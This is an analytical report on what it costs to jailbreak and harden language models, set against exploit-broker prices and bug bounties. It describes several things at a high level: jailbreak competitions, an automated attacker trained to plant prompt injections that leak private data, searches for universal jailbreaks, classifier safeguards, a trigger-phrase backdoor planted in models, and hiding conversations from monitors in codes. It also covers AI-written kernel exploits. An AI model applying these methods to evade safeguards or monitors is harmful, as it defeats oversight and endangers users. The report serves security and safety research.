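Later evidence only weakly supports the forecast. Participants in the 2026 competition broke all 13 models. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from about one success in 200 attempts to one in 12. More capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but the correlation between capability and attack success was only −0.31. With 13 models, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

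Ability does not fully explain the differences in attack success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Participants also did not run out of ideas, as successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition.

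An earlier competition gave nearly the same result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents built on 22 models to break their rules, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute compared the models' GPQA scores with their resistance to attack in this competition and found an R² of 0.097, which means capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models. The correlation is about 0.31 in size, the same as in the 2026 competition. Two weak correlations in the same direction suggest that more capable models may be slightly harder to attack.

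The institute credits the developers' effort for most of the difference. In his talk, Davies contrasts the slight benefit from capability with the fortyfold increase in expert time mentioned earlier. His other comparison is more convincing because it involves only one model. His team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak it for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a thirtyfold difference that the model's general ability can't explain.

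In 2026, human experts were still finding universal jailbreaks in leading models within hours. The forecast could still be right, because it covers only a fixed set of methods and a limited number of attempts. People invent new methods and reuse the exploits they find on later requests. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their automated attackers do not learn in this way.

### Why the studies disagree

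The sharpest conflict is between the UK institute's R² of 0.097 and the 0.83 that Panfilov and colleagues found when they compared targets' exam scores with the highest attack success rate against each. The difference comes partly from the choice of models. Their targets ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to OpenAI's o3, while the competitions used mostly leading models, whose abilities are closer together. A narrower range makes any effect of capability harder to see. Panfilov and colleagues also calculated the 0.83 without the four Llama models, which are the clearest cases of safety training outweighing capability.

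The two studies also measured different things. Panfilov and colleagues had attackers search for a way past each target. The institute's chart shows how often attacks already found in the competition worked on each model, so it is better evidence of the cost of reusing exploits than of the cost of finding them. A capable model could still be vulnerable to old exploits even if new ones are hard to find.

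The findings on model size mostly agree when attack compute is measured in the same units. Howe and colleagues found no reliable benefit from size when they measured attack compute as a share of pretraining compute. They also found that larger models always took more operations to attack, which agrees with the GCG results from Ehghaghi and colleagues.

In the 2026 competition, Anthropic's more capable models were more resistant to attack, with success rates of 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. It is unclear whether capability itself makes a model harder to attack, because a company may also give its best model more safety training. The UK institute points out that capability can also help the attacker. If the main model understands a code or language that the weaker model monitoring it does not, an attacker can use that code or language to hide the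 conversation from the monitor.

A higher cost may not deter attackers if the reward also grows. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Someone who jailbreaks the stronger model therefore gets an assistant that started out more capable and keeps more of its ability.

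## What does a developer spend to find the flaws first?

An attacker can stop searching after finding one flaw, but a developer has to find many, varied enough that training against them also protects the model from attacks nobody has tried yet. When Tseng and colleagues hardened a Go engine over nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the engine to resist them.

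Suppose a model has 100 flaws, and each successful search turns up one of them at random. An attacker needs one success, while a developer needs about 226 to find 90 different flaws and about 519 to find all 100, because more and more searches turn up flaws it already knows about. Fixing 90 flaws raises the attacker's cost from the price of one successful search to the price of ten, but the developer has paid for about 226. The developer gets much more for its money if fixing one flaw also fixes others like it.

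In announcing its automated attacker, *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI argues that human red-teamers can't supply enough attacks, or varied enough ones, for this kind of training. A model trained on a small collection of attacks learns to resist those particular attacks but stays vulnerable to anyone who adapts.

### An attacker trained against many defenders

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the training in *GPT-Red* as a game between an attacker and several defenders. Each round starts from an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code. GPT-Red gets a goal, such as leaking private data, and is allowed to alter one thing the defender will read, such as a web page or an email. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the response and revises. Automatic checks then reject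 the final version if it breaks the scenario's rules.

GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack works. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and still finishes its task, so refusing everything earns it no reward. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then updates both models.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Adding defenders with different strengths led it to look for each one's weaknesses. An attacker trained against nine fixed defenders found attacks that beat one but did not always work on the other eight.

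The GPT-Red run took about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI has not published either amount, or the share of a model's total training compute that this stage uses. If the share were a tenth, the run would have used about a tenth of the compute needed to train the model, close to the ratio for the original ring attack on KataGo. But GPT-Red started from the finished GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had trained weaker versions of the attacker over the previous six months. An outsider would have to pay for a comparable starting model or find one to download.

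GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier GPT-5 model. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios taken from Dziemian and colleagues' prompt-injection competition, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. Part of its advantage came from being able to test and revise its attacks. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write one attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

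### How well the training worked

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the new model without the additional safeguards it has in deployment.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red posing as a user who tries to override the developer's instructions | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | under 4% |
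| Recorded human attacks from the competition | none |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The last row is the hardest test, because the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also excluded all coding tasks from training. The model still resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these sets, and 89% in the best case.

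If attempts are independent, an attacker as good as GPT-Red would need at least 25 attempts on average to succeed in the competition's scenarios. That is few for anyone who has such an attacker and can keep trying. At a success rate of 0.05%, the average is 2,000 attempts.

These results probably overstate how hard GPT-5.6 is to attack. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. During the tests, GPT-Red could revise its attacks but could not learn from one test to the next. The hardened Go engines beat the adversaries they had trained against, but lost once adversaries were trained against the hardened versions. The equivalent test here would be to retrain GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6, and the published results don't include one.

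GPT-Red also had less training on jailbreaks, on attacks spread over several messages, and on attacks hidden in images. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests of the model alone, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5.

### Searching for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, reports that separate automated searches for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours. That is about 29,000 GPU-days, compared with 21,681 on a slower chip for the 2022 KataGo network. At an assumed $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, the searches cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million. For a model that cost between $100 million and $1 billion, that is 0.07% to 1.4% of the build cost.

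The best jailbreak from this search barely reduced the model's ability. When the safeguards were off, GPT-5.6 solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. When the safeguards were on, the model solved 10% of the tasks with the jailbreak at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. A jailbreak that works on 90% of exchanges would get through 100 of them unblocked about once in 38,000 tries. The real protection is weaker because an attacker can retry a blocked request, though OpenAI watches for accounts that keep trying. Even so, a developer may not have to find every flaw that unlocks a single answer.

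Four private companies also tested the safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they found. The UK AI Security Institute's experts still broke the safeguards in every round of their own tests. OpenAI's automated search missed jailbreaks that the institute found, although it cost several hundred to more than a thousand times as much as six hours of expert work at the $200 an hour assumed earlier.

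OpenAI gave the institute's researchers the exact wording of the policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on which messages the classifiers had flagged. A criminal would not have this information and would presumably need longer, but nobody has published how much longer.

### How the defender's compute grows with the model

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Jeremy Canale estimated how much compute a defender needs as models grow. He reanalysed Howe and colleagues' adversarial training of Pythia models that sort email into spam and ordinary mail. For eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, he added up the compute used to find attacks and train against them until at most 10% of attacks succeeded. Each model also had to stay within two percentage points of its original accuracy on ordinary email.

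The compute needed followed a power law, where N is the number of parameters:

defence compute = a × N^0.60

Doubling N multiplies the defence compute by 2^0.60, or about 1.52. All the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so doubling N also doubles the pretraining compute. The ratio of defence compute to pretraining compute is therefore multiplied by 1.52 ÷ 2, or 0.76. It fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model in the range to 0.03% for the largest, which was about 340 times bigger.

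With 95% confidence, the exponent is between 0.42 and 0.78, so doubling the model's size raises the defence compute by 34% to 72%. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, although the estimate for comparing word lengths was too uncertain to rule out a constant share.

This result is compatible with Howe and colleagues' finding that attackers gain when both sides double their compute. Their study varied the amount of defence for a model of a given size, whereas Canale varied the model's size and held the target and the number of attack steps fixed. An attack with the same number of steps also takes about twice as much compute against a model twice as large.

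The exponent may be too low, because Howe and colleagues trained models of different sizes differently. The smallest model went through 60 rounds, while the largest went through only 5, in which the attacks grew stronger more quickly. The compute measured for defending the small models was therefore probably higher than necessary. The compute needed may also rise faster among the larger models, though the evidence for this is not statistically clear.

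A more serious limitation is that the defender trained against the same kind of attack that the test used. When the models trained on a weaker attack instead, none reached the 10% target, so no exponent can be calculated for them. The best results still let 15% to 35% of the stronger attacks through.

Extending the power law to a model with a trillion parameters gives about 0.003% of the pretraining cost, or $30,000 for a model that cost $1 billion to pretrain. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks alone probably cost more than 20 times that. This gap is expected because the power law comes from a test that used one kind of attack on a spam filter, which has to make only one kind of decision.

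Canale also compared fixing a known flaw with fixing an unknown one. He planted a hidden flaw in five Qwen2.5 models, so that a certain phrase in the prompt made them give a hostile reply. Safety training that included the phrase removed the flaw with 128 to 256 examples, but the flaw survived in four of the five models when the training left the phrase out.

### What safeguards cost to run

A developer that screens conversations with classifiers needs more compute and wrongly refuses some requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) found that Anthropic's early system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000.

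*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation needed to screen conversations by using a small program, called a linear probe, for the first check. While the main model writes an answer, the probe checks the numbers that the model is already computing. If they look suspicious, a larger classifier checks the question and answer together. The probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

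The table compares this system with three others the same researchers tested. A high-risk flaw is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Compute relative to the older system | High-risk flaws per million attack queries (number found) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 (13) | 0.073% |
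| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 (2) | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 (5) | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 (1) | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the original safeguards' compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, which is consistent with 3.5% of the original system's 23.7%, or 0.8%. A company that spends $1 billion a year running its models would pay about $10 million a year for the new system and $237 million for the original. Even the new system would cost several times as much each year as OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks.

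The improvement in security is less certain than the saving. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the new system and found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours of work. Because they found only one, the true rate of such flaws could be as high as 28 per million queries, which is above the older system's measured rate. No attack got the new system to answer all eight questions in detail. The third system in the table also passed that test, but experts outside the bounty programme later broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort.

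Refusing 0.05% of requests means refusing 500 in every million, some of which will be real attempts at misuse. But an average across all users doesn't show how much the safeguards hinder people whose work resembles an attack. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it expected to block many legitimate questions from biologists and pass them to a less capable model.

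Fixing a flaw can add to this cost. Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks their method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. Before the launch, the company had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem. Estimates based on compute omit both their wages and the work they left undone.

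### Has finding one flaw become expensive?

Some of this evidence suggests that finding any serious flaw in the best-defended models now takes a lot of work. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack that FAR.AI ran, and Anthropic's red-teamers worked for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for the new classifiers. Someone who relies on published methods or has no experience of jailbreaking probably has to do much more work than a few years ago.

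The time experts need to find a flaw seems to have risen much less. The Decoder reported that the UK institute needed six hours to break GPT-5.5, and the institute often needed only hours for GPT-5.6, despite OpenAI's much larger search for flaws. Privileged access may explain part of this, but finding a single flaw would take as much effort as OpenAI's search only if that access saved the experts thousands of hours. More likely, a thorough search now takes a lot of effort, while a skilled attacker can still find one flaw with fairly little.

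The size of a developer's search is a poor guide to the cost of finding the first flaw, because the developer keeps searching afterward. OpenAI has not published how many of its 700,000 GPU-hours it had used when it found the first universal jailbreak. If it had used 1% of them, finding that jailbreak cost $7,000 to $14,000 in computing.

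## What do bug bounties and zero-day prices reveal about the cost of finding flaws?

Developers of language models have offered outsiders up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. Brokers advertise more than a hundred times as much for a way to take over an iPhone. People have traded flaws in ordinary software for about two decades, leaving a long record of prices to compare with the cost of finding those flaws.

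The two kinds of buyers have opposite aims. A system's owner runs a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws so that the owner can fix them. A broker buys zero-days, which are flaws the maker does not yet know about, and resells them to customers such as police forces and intelligence agencies. A fix would make the purchase useless, so the broker pays the finder to keep the flaw secret and, usually, to sell it to nobody else.

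### One iPhone exploit, two buyers

Suppose a small team wants to take over an iPhone by sending it a message that the owner never has to open. The team finds a flaw in the code that processes incoming messages and uses it to run its own program. That program can reach very little because the iPhone confines each app to a "sandbox", so the team needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox and a third to control the kernel, the core of the operating system. Used together, the three flaws form an exploit chain. This chain is "zero-click" because the victim does nothing, whereas a one-click chain needs the victim to tap a link.

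In *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026), Ellis, the founder of the bounty company Bugcrowd, blames much of the confusion about prices on people failing to distinguish between a bare flaw, a reliable exploit for it, a full exploit chain, and access to one person's phone.

The team could report its chain to Apple. In November 2025, the company doubled its top award for a zero-click chain to $2 million. Bonuses can raise the total above $5 million if the chain gets past Lockdown Mode, a setting for people at high risk of attack, or if the flaws are in test versions of the software. The team can prove how much control its exploit gives by capturing markers that Apple has built into its operating systems. Apple pays once it has checked the exploit, then fixes the flaws and credits the team.

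The team could instead approach Crowdfense, a broker based in Dubai. In 2024 it offered up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit chain and up to $5 million for an Android one, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI research agents compiled from court records, leaks, price lists and press reports. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* puts the broker's highest offer at $9 million, for a zero-click chain delivered by text message.

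A middleman may arrange the sale. Ellis describes one firm that took a 15% commission from governments and 17% from companies. Its sellers received part of the price after about two weeks of testing and the rest over three to six months. The team has to keep the exploit secret during that time and may have to repair it whenever Apple updates its software.

Crowdfense's top iPhone offer of $7 million is 3.5 times Apple's basic award of $2 million. But according to the price compilation, brokers have historically paid only 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum, which would be $2.1 million to $4.9 million here, or about $1.8 million to $4.2 million after a 15% commission. Apple's award falls within the after-commission range, so a team with an excellent exploit chain may not have to give up much money to get the flaws fixed.

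Other buyers offer less. In March 2025, Google offered up to $1 million for a zero-click exploit that took lasting control of Titan M, the security chip in its Pixel phones. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, was offering $2.5 million for a chain of exploits for a phone in August 2025.

| Buyer | What it wants | Highest offer |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdfense, 2024 | Zero-click chain sent by text message | $9 million |
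| Crowdfense, 2024 | iPhone chain | $5–7 million |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | Android chain | $5 million |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | Chrome exploit | $3 million |
| Operation Zero, August 2025 | iPhone or Android chain | $2.5 million |
| Apple, from November 2025 | Zero-click iPhone chain | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses |
| Apple, from November 2025 | One-click iPhone chain | $1 million |
| Google, March 2025 | Zero-click, lasting control of Titan M | $1 million |

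Most bounties are far smaller than these amounts. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports a record total of over $17 million in awards for 2025. According to heise online, Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers, up from $11.8 million to 660 the year before, so the average per researcher rose from about $17,900 to $22,900. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports that Chrome accounted for $3.7 million of the total. Android and Google's devices accounted for $2.9 million, which is less than Crowdfense offers for a single chain.

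Apple has paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each. That average doesn't show what it costs to find a flaw, because it leaves out everyone who searched and earned nothing. It also mixes rewards for complete exploit chains with rewards for minor bugs, for which Apple now pays $1,000.

### Did phones become harder to break?

Zerodium, a broker that published its prices, offered $1 million for an iPhone exploit in 2015. It had halved the offer by the following August (Fortune, 2016), but raised it to $1.5 million a month later. It next raised the offer in January 2019, to $2 million (SecurityWeek, *Zerodium Offers $2 Million for iOS Hacks*). Crowdfense was offering up to $3 million that year and up to $7 million by 2024.

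The price grew by about 24% a year from the 2015 offer of $1 million to Crowdfense's $7 million. The $1 million offer was a short promotion, though, and the price grew by about 34% a year from Zerodium's usual $500,000. US consumer prices rose by only about a third over those nine years, so inflation explains little of the increase.

Apple World Today quotes Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, as saying that prices directly follow how hard it is to build a full exploit chain, and that the iPhone and Android systems of 2016 were much harder to exploit than earlier versions. Apple also says that its newer defences make working exploits slower and more expensive to develop. Both had a commercial interest in making these claims, but outside researchers would hardly dispute that phones have become harder to break.

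The price lists also contain changes that difficulty alone can't explain. In 2016, Zerodium offered 7.5 times as much for an iPhone chain as for an Android one. Three years later, it offered $2.5 million for Android and $2 million for the iPhone. If those prices had followed only difficulty, Android would have become about nine times harder to exploit relative to the iPhone.

Operation Zero's prices moved even more abruptly. In September 2023 it raised its top phone offer from $200,000 to $20 million, citing "high demand on the market", according to SecurityWeek. By August 2025 it had reduced the offer to $2.5 million. These price changes were much larger than any change in how hard phones were to break into.

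Apple's increases also reflect which attacks it wants to learn about. In 2025 it doubled the maximum reward for zero-click chains but quadrupled the maximum for one-click chains, from $250,000 to $1 million. Apple said it was paying more for the kinds of attack that real spyware uses and less for kinds it rarely sees.

Price lists alone can't show how much of the rise in prices came from harder targets. Measuring that would require records of how many months of expert work an exploit chain took in 2015 and how many it takes now. Nobody seems to have published such records, and the best evidence on working time is older.

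### How long exploits took to build

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, obtained from a private group of exploit developers. Once the group had found a usable flaw, it took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. Almost a third of the exploits were finished within a week, and only 10% took more than 90 days, with the slowest taking 955.

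Ablon and Bogart's 22 days include about 16 working days, so one expert working full time at $200 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for jailbreak experts, would cost about $26,000. At that rate, even the slowest exploit would have cost about $1.1 million.

These amounts exclude the cost of finding the flaw. If finding a flaw took ten times as long as building the exploit, the total would be about $280,000 per flaw and $840,000 for a chain of three, still well below Zerodium's $1.5 million offer of 2016. Apple wrote in 2025 that spyware chains cost "millions of dollars to develop". If that is right, the work required has probably grown a great deal, although Apple gives no breakdown and may be counting more than labour.

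Ablon and Bogart conclude that most of an exploit's price comes from its value to the buyer and the shortage of alternatives, rather than from labour. They add that a serious attacker can afford a zero-day for almost any target.

Exploits also stayed useful for a long time, with an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after discovery (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

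In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile. That seems too low for an average life of 6.9 years, which implies that about 13% were lost each year if the risk was constant. The 5.7% is a median of yearly percentages that varied widely, so 13% is probably the better guide for someone planning to keep an exploit for several years.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the sample is small and may be unusual. It also counts only flaws that became public, so it would miss any that a rival agency also found and kept secret. Another RAND study found that flaws in the software that runs computer networks last about three years on average. Ellis thinks the 2017 figures almost certainly overstate how long an exploit lasts today, because AI now helps software makers find and fix flaws faster.

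### What else the buyer pays for

Prices for the same exploit can differ widely, even though the work behind it doesn't change. When the security researcher Charlie Miller sold an exploit for Linux, one US agency offered him $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if it worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. The price compilation also lists a 2024 advertisement for an exploit in a company's network equipment. The seller asked half a bitcoin for a copy and twice that for exclusive rights.

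Some buyers can spread the price of an exploit over many customers. NSO Group sells governments Pegasus, a program that spies on phones. According to a leaked 2016 price list, it charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for the first ten phones. At those prices, two new customers would have paid $2.3 million, more than the $1.5 million that Zerodium was offering for a chain of iPhone exploits.

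A system update may break an exploit chain without fixing the underlying flaws, and someone then has to adapt the chain. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month. After three years, the maintenance would have cost more than the chain itself. A price that includes maintenance therefore covers much work other than finding the flaws.

Sellers also need compensation for legal risk and for the chance that the flaw becomes public. The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Magnet Forensics, a Canadian company that sells phone-hacking tools to police. Magnet accuses a former contractor of passing details of an iPhone flaw to a rival, which then published them on its blog. The contractor had worked on the flaw for several months, according to Antipov's *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для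 того, чтобы закрыть* (2026). Magnet argues that the publication drew Apple's attention and that a fix would make the tool much less valuable to customers.

Actual sales are hard to compare with public offers. The compilation relies heavily on the case of Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor who stole eight exploits and sold them to Operation Zero for $1.3 million. That is an average of about $162,500 each, compared with a top public offer of $20 million. But the $20 million was for a complete zero-click phone chain, which the eight exploits may not have included. A thief with few possible buyers also has little bargaining power. The case shows that public offers are a poor guide to sale prices, but it doesn't show how far below those offers exploits generally sell.

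Customers may also pay more than a broker's list suggests. *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*, a set of reading notes by blkstone (2017), quotes a passage from Ablon and Bogart about a research firm that charged three to five times Zerodium's published prices. Those prices were what Zerodium would pay a finder, while the firm was presumably describing what it charged the final user.

A single sale reveals even less about the cost of the search. Once a team has found a flaw, it will take the best offer whether the search cost $10,000 or $1 million. Over many sales, average earnings give a rough upper limit on the average discovery cost for people who search for a living, since they can't keep selling at a loss. The limit doesn't hold for hobbyists, and it may be far too high for experts whose rare skills let them charge well above their costs.

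### Schechter's plan to measure security by price

Schechter wanted a market that would bring the price of a flaw closer to the cost of finding it. He proposed using rewards to measure a system's "Cost To Break", the expected cost of the cheapest attack.

A company can find an upper bound on the cost of breaking a rival's product by offering a reward for an exploit. If somebody sells one for $50,000, breaking the product costs at most $50,000, because a criminal could have bought the exploit for the same amount. The company can find a lower bound for its own product by paying for every new flaw people report and fixing each one until the reports stop. Schechter argues that if nobody reports another flaw for $50,000, breaking the product costs at least that much.

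A company whose lower bound exceeds its rival's upper bound can claim to have the safer product without the rival's consent. Buyers need some reason to believe the claim, so Schechter suggested that a trusted third party check the exploit and the price without revealing the flaw to the rival.

A high reward could make the company overpay for flaws that people can find cheaply. Schechter proposed starting with a low reward and raising it over time. A person who can find a flaw for $5,000 would like to wait for the reward to reach $50,000, but someone else might report it first.

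The upper bound is a fairly convincing measure of what a criminal would have to pay, although the seller might have spent more on the search and sold at a loss. The lower bound holds only if everyone who can find a flaw knows about the reward, trusts the company to pay it, and has no better offer.

Until November 2025, Apple's top award for a zero-click exploit chain was $1 million. Meanwhile, Apple was seeing spyware makers use such chains against its customers instead of submitting them for the award. Even if Apple had received no chains at that price, this wouldn't have shown that none was available for that amount.

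Even honest searchers may stay away from a reward that exceeds their expected costs, because only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Suppose a search costs s and has probability p of finding a flaw, so that the expected discovery cost is s/p. The reward is R, and a finder has probability f of being the first to report. Searching is then worthwhile only if

p × f × R > s, or equivalently s/p < f × R

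If nobody searches for a flaw, finding one probably costs more than f × R, the chance of being first times the reward. With an even chance of being first and a $2 million reward, this lower bound is $1 million. The bound is lower still if searchers dislike risk, since they may work for months and earn nothing.

Software also keeps changing. Schechter took as his model a long-running challenge by the security company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 to anyone who broke its encryption keys. Those keys stayed the same, so each year without a winner added to the evidence that they were hard to break. But a phone's operating system gets new code several times a year. Every update can add flaws that nobody has had time to look for, so the company has to start measuring again.

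The measurement is also expensive for a large product. If a system has 200 flaws that each cost between $500,000 and $1 million to find, the company must pay out at least $100 million in bounties before it can show that finding another flaw costs at least $1 million. Apple has paid about a third of that since 2020.

### What a phone costs to build

The ratio also needs a build cost, and companies rarely publish one for a single piece of software. One alternative is to estimate the cost of writing the code again from scratch. The Linux Foundation, which supports the development of Linux, did this in 2008 for the Linux kernel, which is also the core of Android. It used a standard formula based on the records of past software projects:

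person-months of work = 4.65 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.12

The kernel then had about 6.8 million lines, which gives roughly 7,600 person-years of work. At $182,000 per person-year, including overheads, that comes to about $1.4 billion. The kernel has since passed 40 million lines, counting comments. The same formula and wages now give about $10 billion, although much of the new code supports hardware that no phone contains.

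Apple reported spending about $31 billion on research and development in its 2024 financial year, a total that covers chips, laptops and everything else it designs. If a tenth of that went into the iPhone's operating system, Apple spent about $3.1 billion on the system in that year alone. The system also contains many earlier years of work, so the full build cost must be several times higher.

| Exploit price | Build cost | Price as a share of build cost |
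|---|---|---|
| $50,000, Miller's sale of a Linux exploit | $1.4 billion, Linux kernel in 2008 | 0.004% |
| $5 million, Crowdfense's Android offer | $1.4 billion, Linux kernel in 2008 | 0.4% |
| $5 million, Crowdfense's Android offer | $10 billion, Linux kernel now | 0.05% |
| $2 million, Apple's basic top award | $3.1 billion, one assumed year of iPhone software | 0.06% |
| $7 million, Crowdfense's iPhone offer | $3.1 billion, one assumed year of iPhone software | 0.2% |
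| $20 million, Operation Zero's 2023 offer | $3.1 billion, one assumed year of iPhone software | 0.6% |

Only the top row is based on a completed sale. The others use advertised maximums, which may be several times what sellers receive. The build costs could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and the one-tenth share of Apple's spending is a guess. The Android rows also leave out everything Google and phone makers have added to the kernel. Most of these problems make the ratio look too high, since they raise the exploit's price or lower the build cost.

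The table is too rough to show whether an iPhone or an Android phone is harder to exploit relative to its cost. But the ratios are all so small that even large errors would leave them far below the 10% for the ring attack on KataGo. An iPhone chain would have to cost $310 million, over 15 times the highest offer in the table, to reach 10% of a single year's assumed spending.

Comparing the price of an exploit chain with spending on defence alone would give a higher ratio. Apple has not published its security spending, but if it employed 500 security engineers (an invented number) at $400,000 a year each, they would cost $200 million a year. A $7 million chain would be 3.5% of that.

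### Why record prices are still small

An attacker needs only a handful of mistakes in an operating system that Apple has to build in full. Ablon and Bogart cite research on OpenBSD, which is written with unusual care, that found up to 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the 2008 Linux kernel would have had more than 200, and an exploit chain might need two or three.

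By the Linux Foundation's formula, doubling the amount of code multiplies the build cost by about 2.2. If the new code is as good as the old, the number of flaws also doubles. A searcher still has to read about as many lines to find a flaw, so the discovery cost stays about the same, and its ratio to the build cost falls by more than half. Better defences can counteract this by making each flaw harder to use or by forcing attackers to chain more flaws together. Phone makers have done both, but the price of an exploit chain is still far below the cost of building the phone's software.

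Cheaper ways to get the same information also limit what buyers will pay. Ellis cites leaked documents from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for government clients, showing that it charged about $55,000 to break into Vietnam's economy ministry. An agency that can steal a password or bribe an employee has little reason to pay $7 million for a phone exploit, however much the phone cost to develop.

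A chain can still be expensive for each person attacked. Apple has more than 2.35 billion devices in use, but says spyware makers aim their chains at very few people. If a buyer uses a $7 million chain on 100 phones, it costs $70,000 per phone. Using it on a million phones would reduce that to $7, but Apple would almost certainly notice and fix the flaws.

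## How has AI changed the cost of finding software flaws?

Anthropic spent under $20,000 on a search of OpenBSD that found a 27-year-old bug, about a hundredth of Apple's top base award for an iPhone exploit chain. The OpenBSD bug only lets an attacker crash a machine, while the iPhone chain takes control of a phone. But experts had been auditing OpenBSD for decades, and the search needed little more from a person than a one-paragraph prompt.

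### How the search worked

Carlini and colleagues put each program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find a vulnerability. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies then took different files, starting with the highest-rated, so they would not all report the same flaw. Each copy read the code, formed a guess, ran the program to test that guess and wrote a report. A final copy read the reports and filtered out the unimportant ones.

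Most of the bugs were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. A standard tool detects these errors reliably, so the model could discard wrong guesses with little effort. The model also found logic errors, such as login checks that a stranger can bypass, but no tool can confirm those automatically.

The researchers ran the same search several hundred times on FFmpeg, a video-processing library that others had tested with random files for years. The runs cost about $10,000 in total and found several important flaws. If "several hundred" means 300 to 500, each run cost $20 to $33, close to the average for OpenBSD. One of the FFmpeg flaws was 16 years old, though Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

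### From a flaw to a working exploit

To estimate the cost of the second step, the researchers used flaws in the Linux kernel that other people had already found and fixed. They gave the model a list of 100, and it chose 40 that looked exploitable. They then asked it to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. They described two successes in detail. One cost under $1,000 in model usage and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day.

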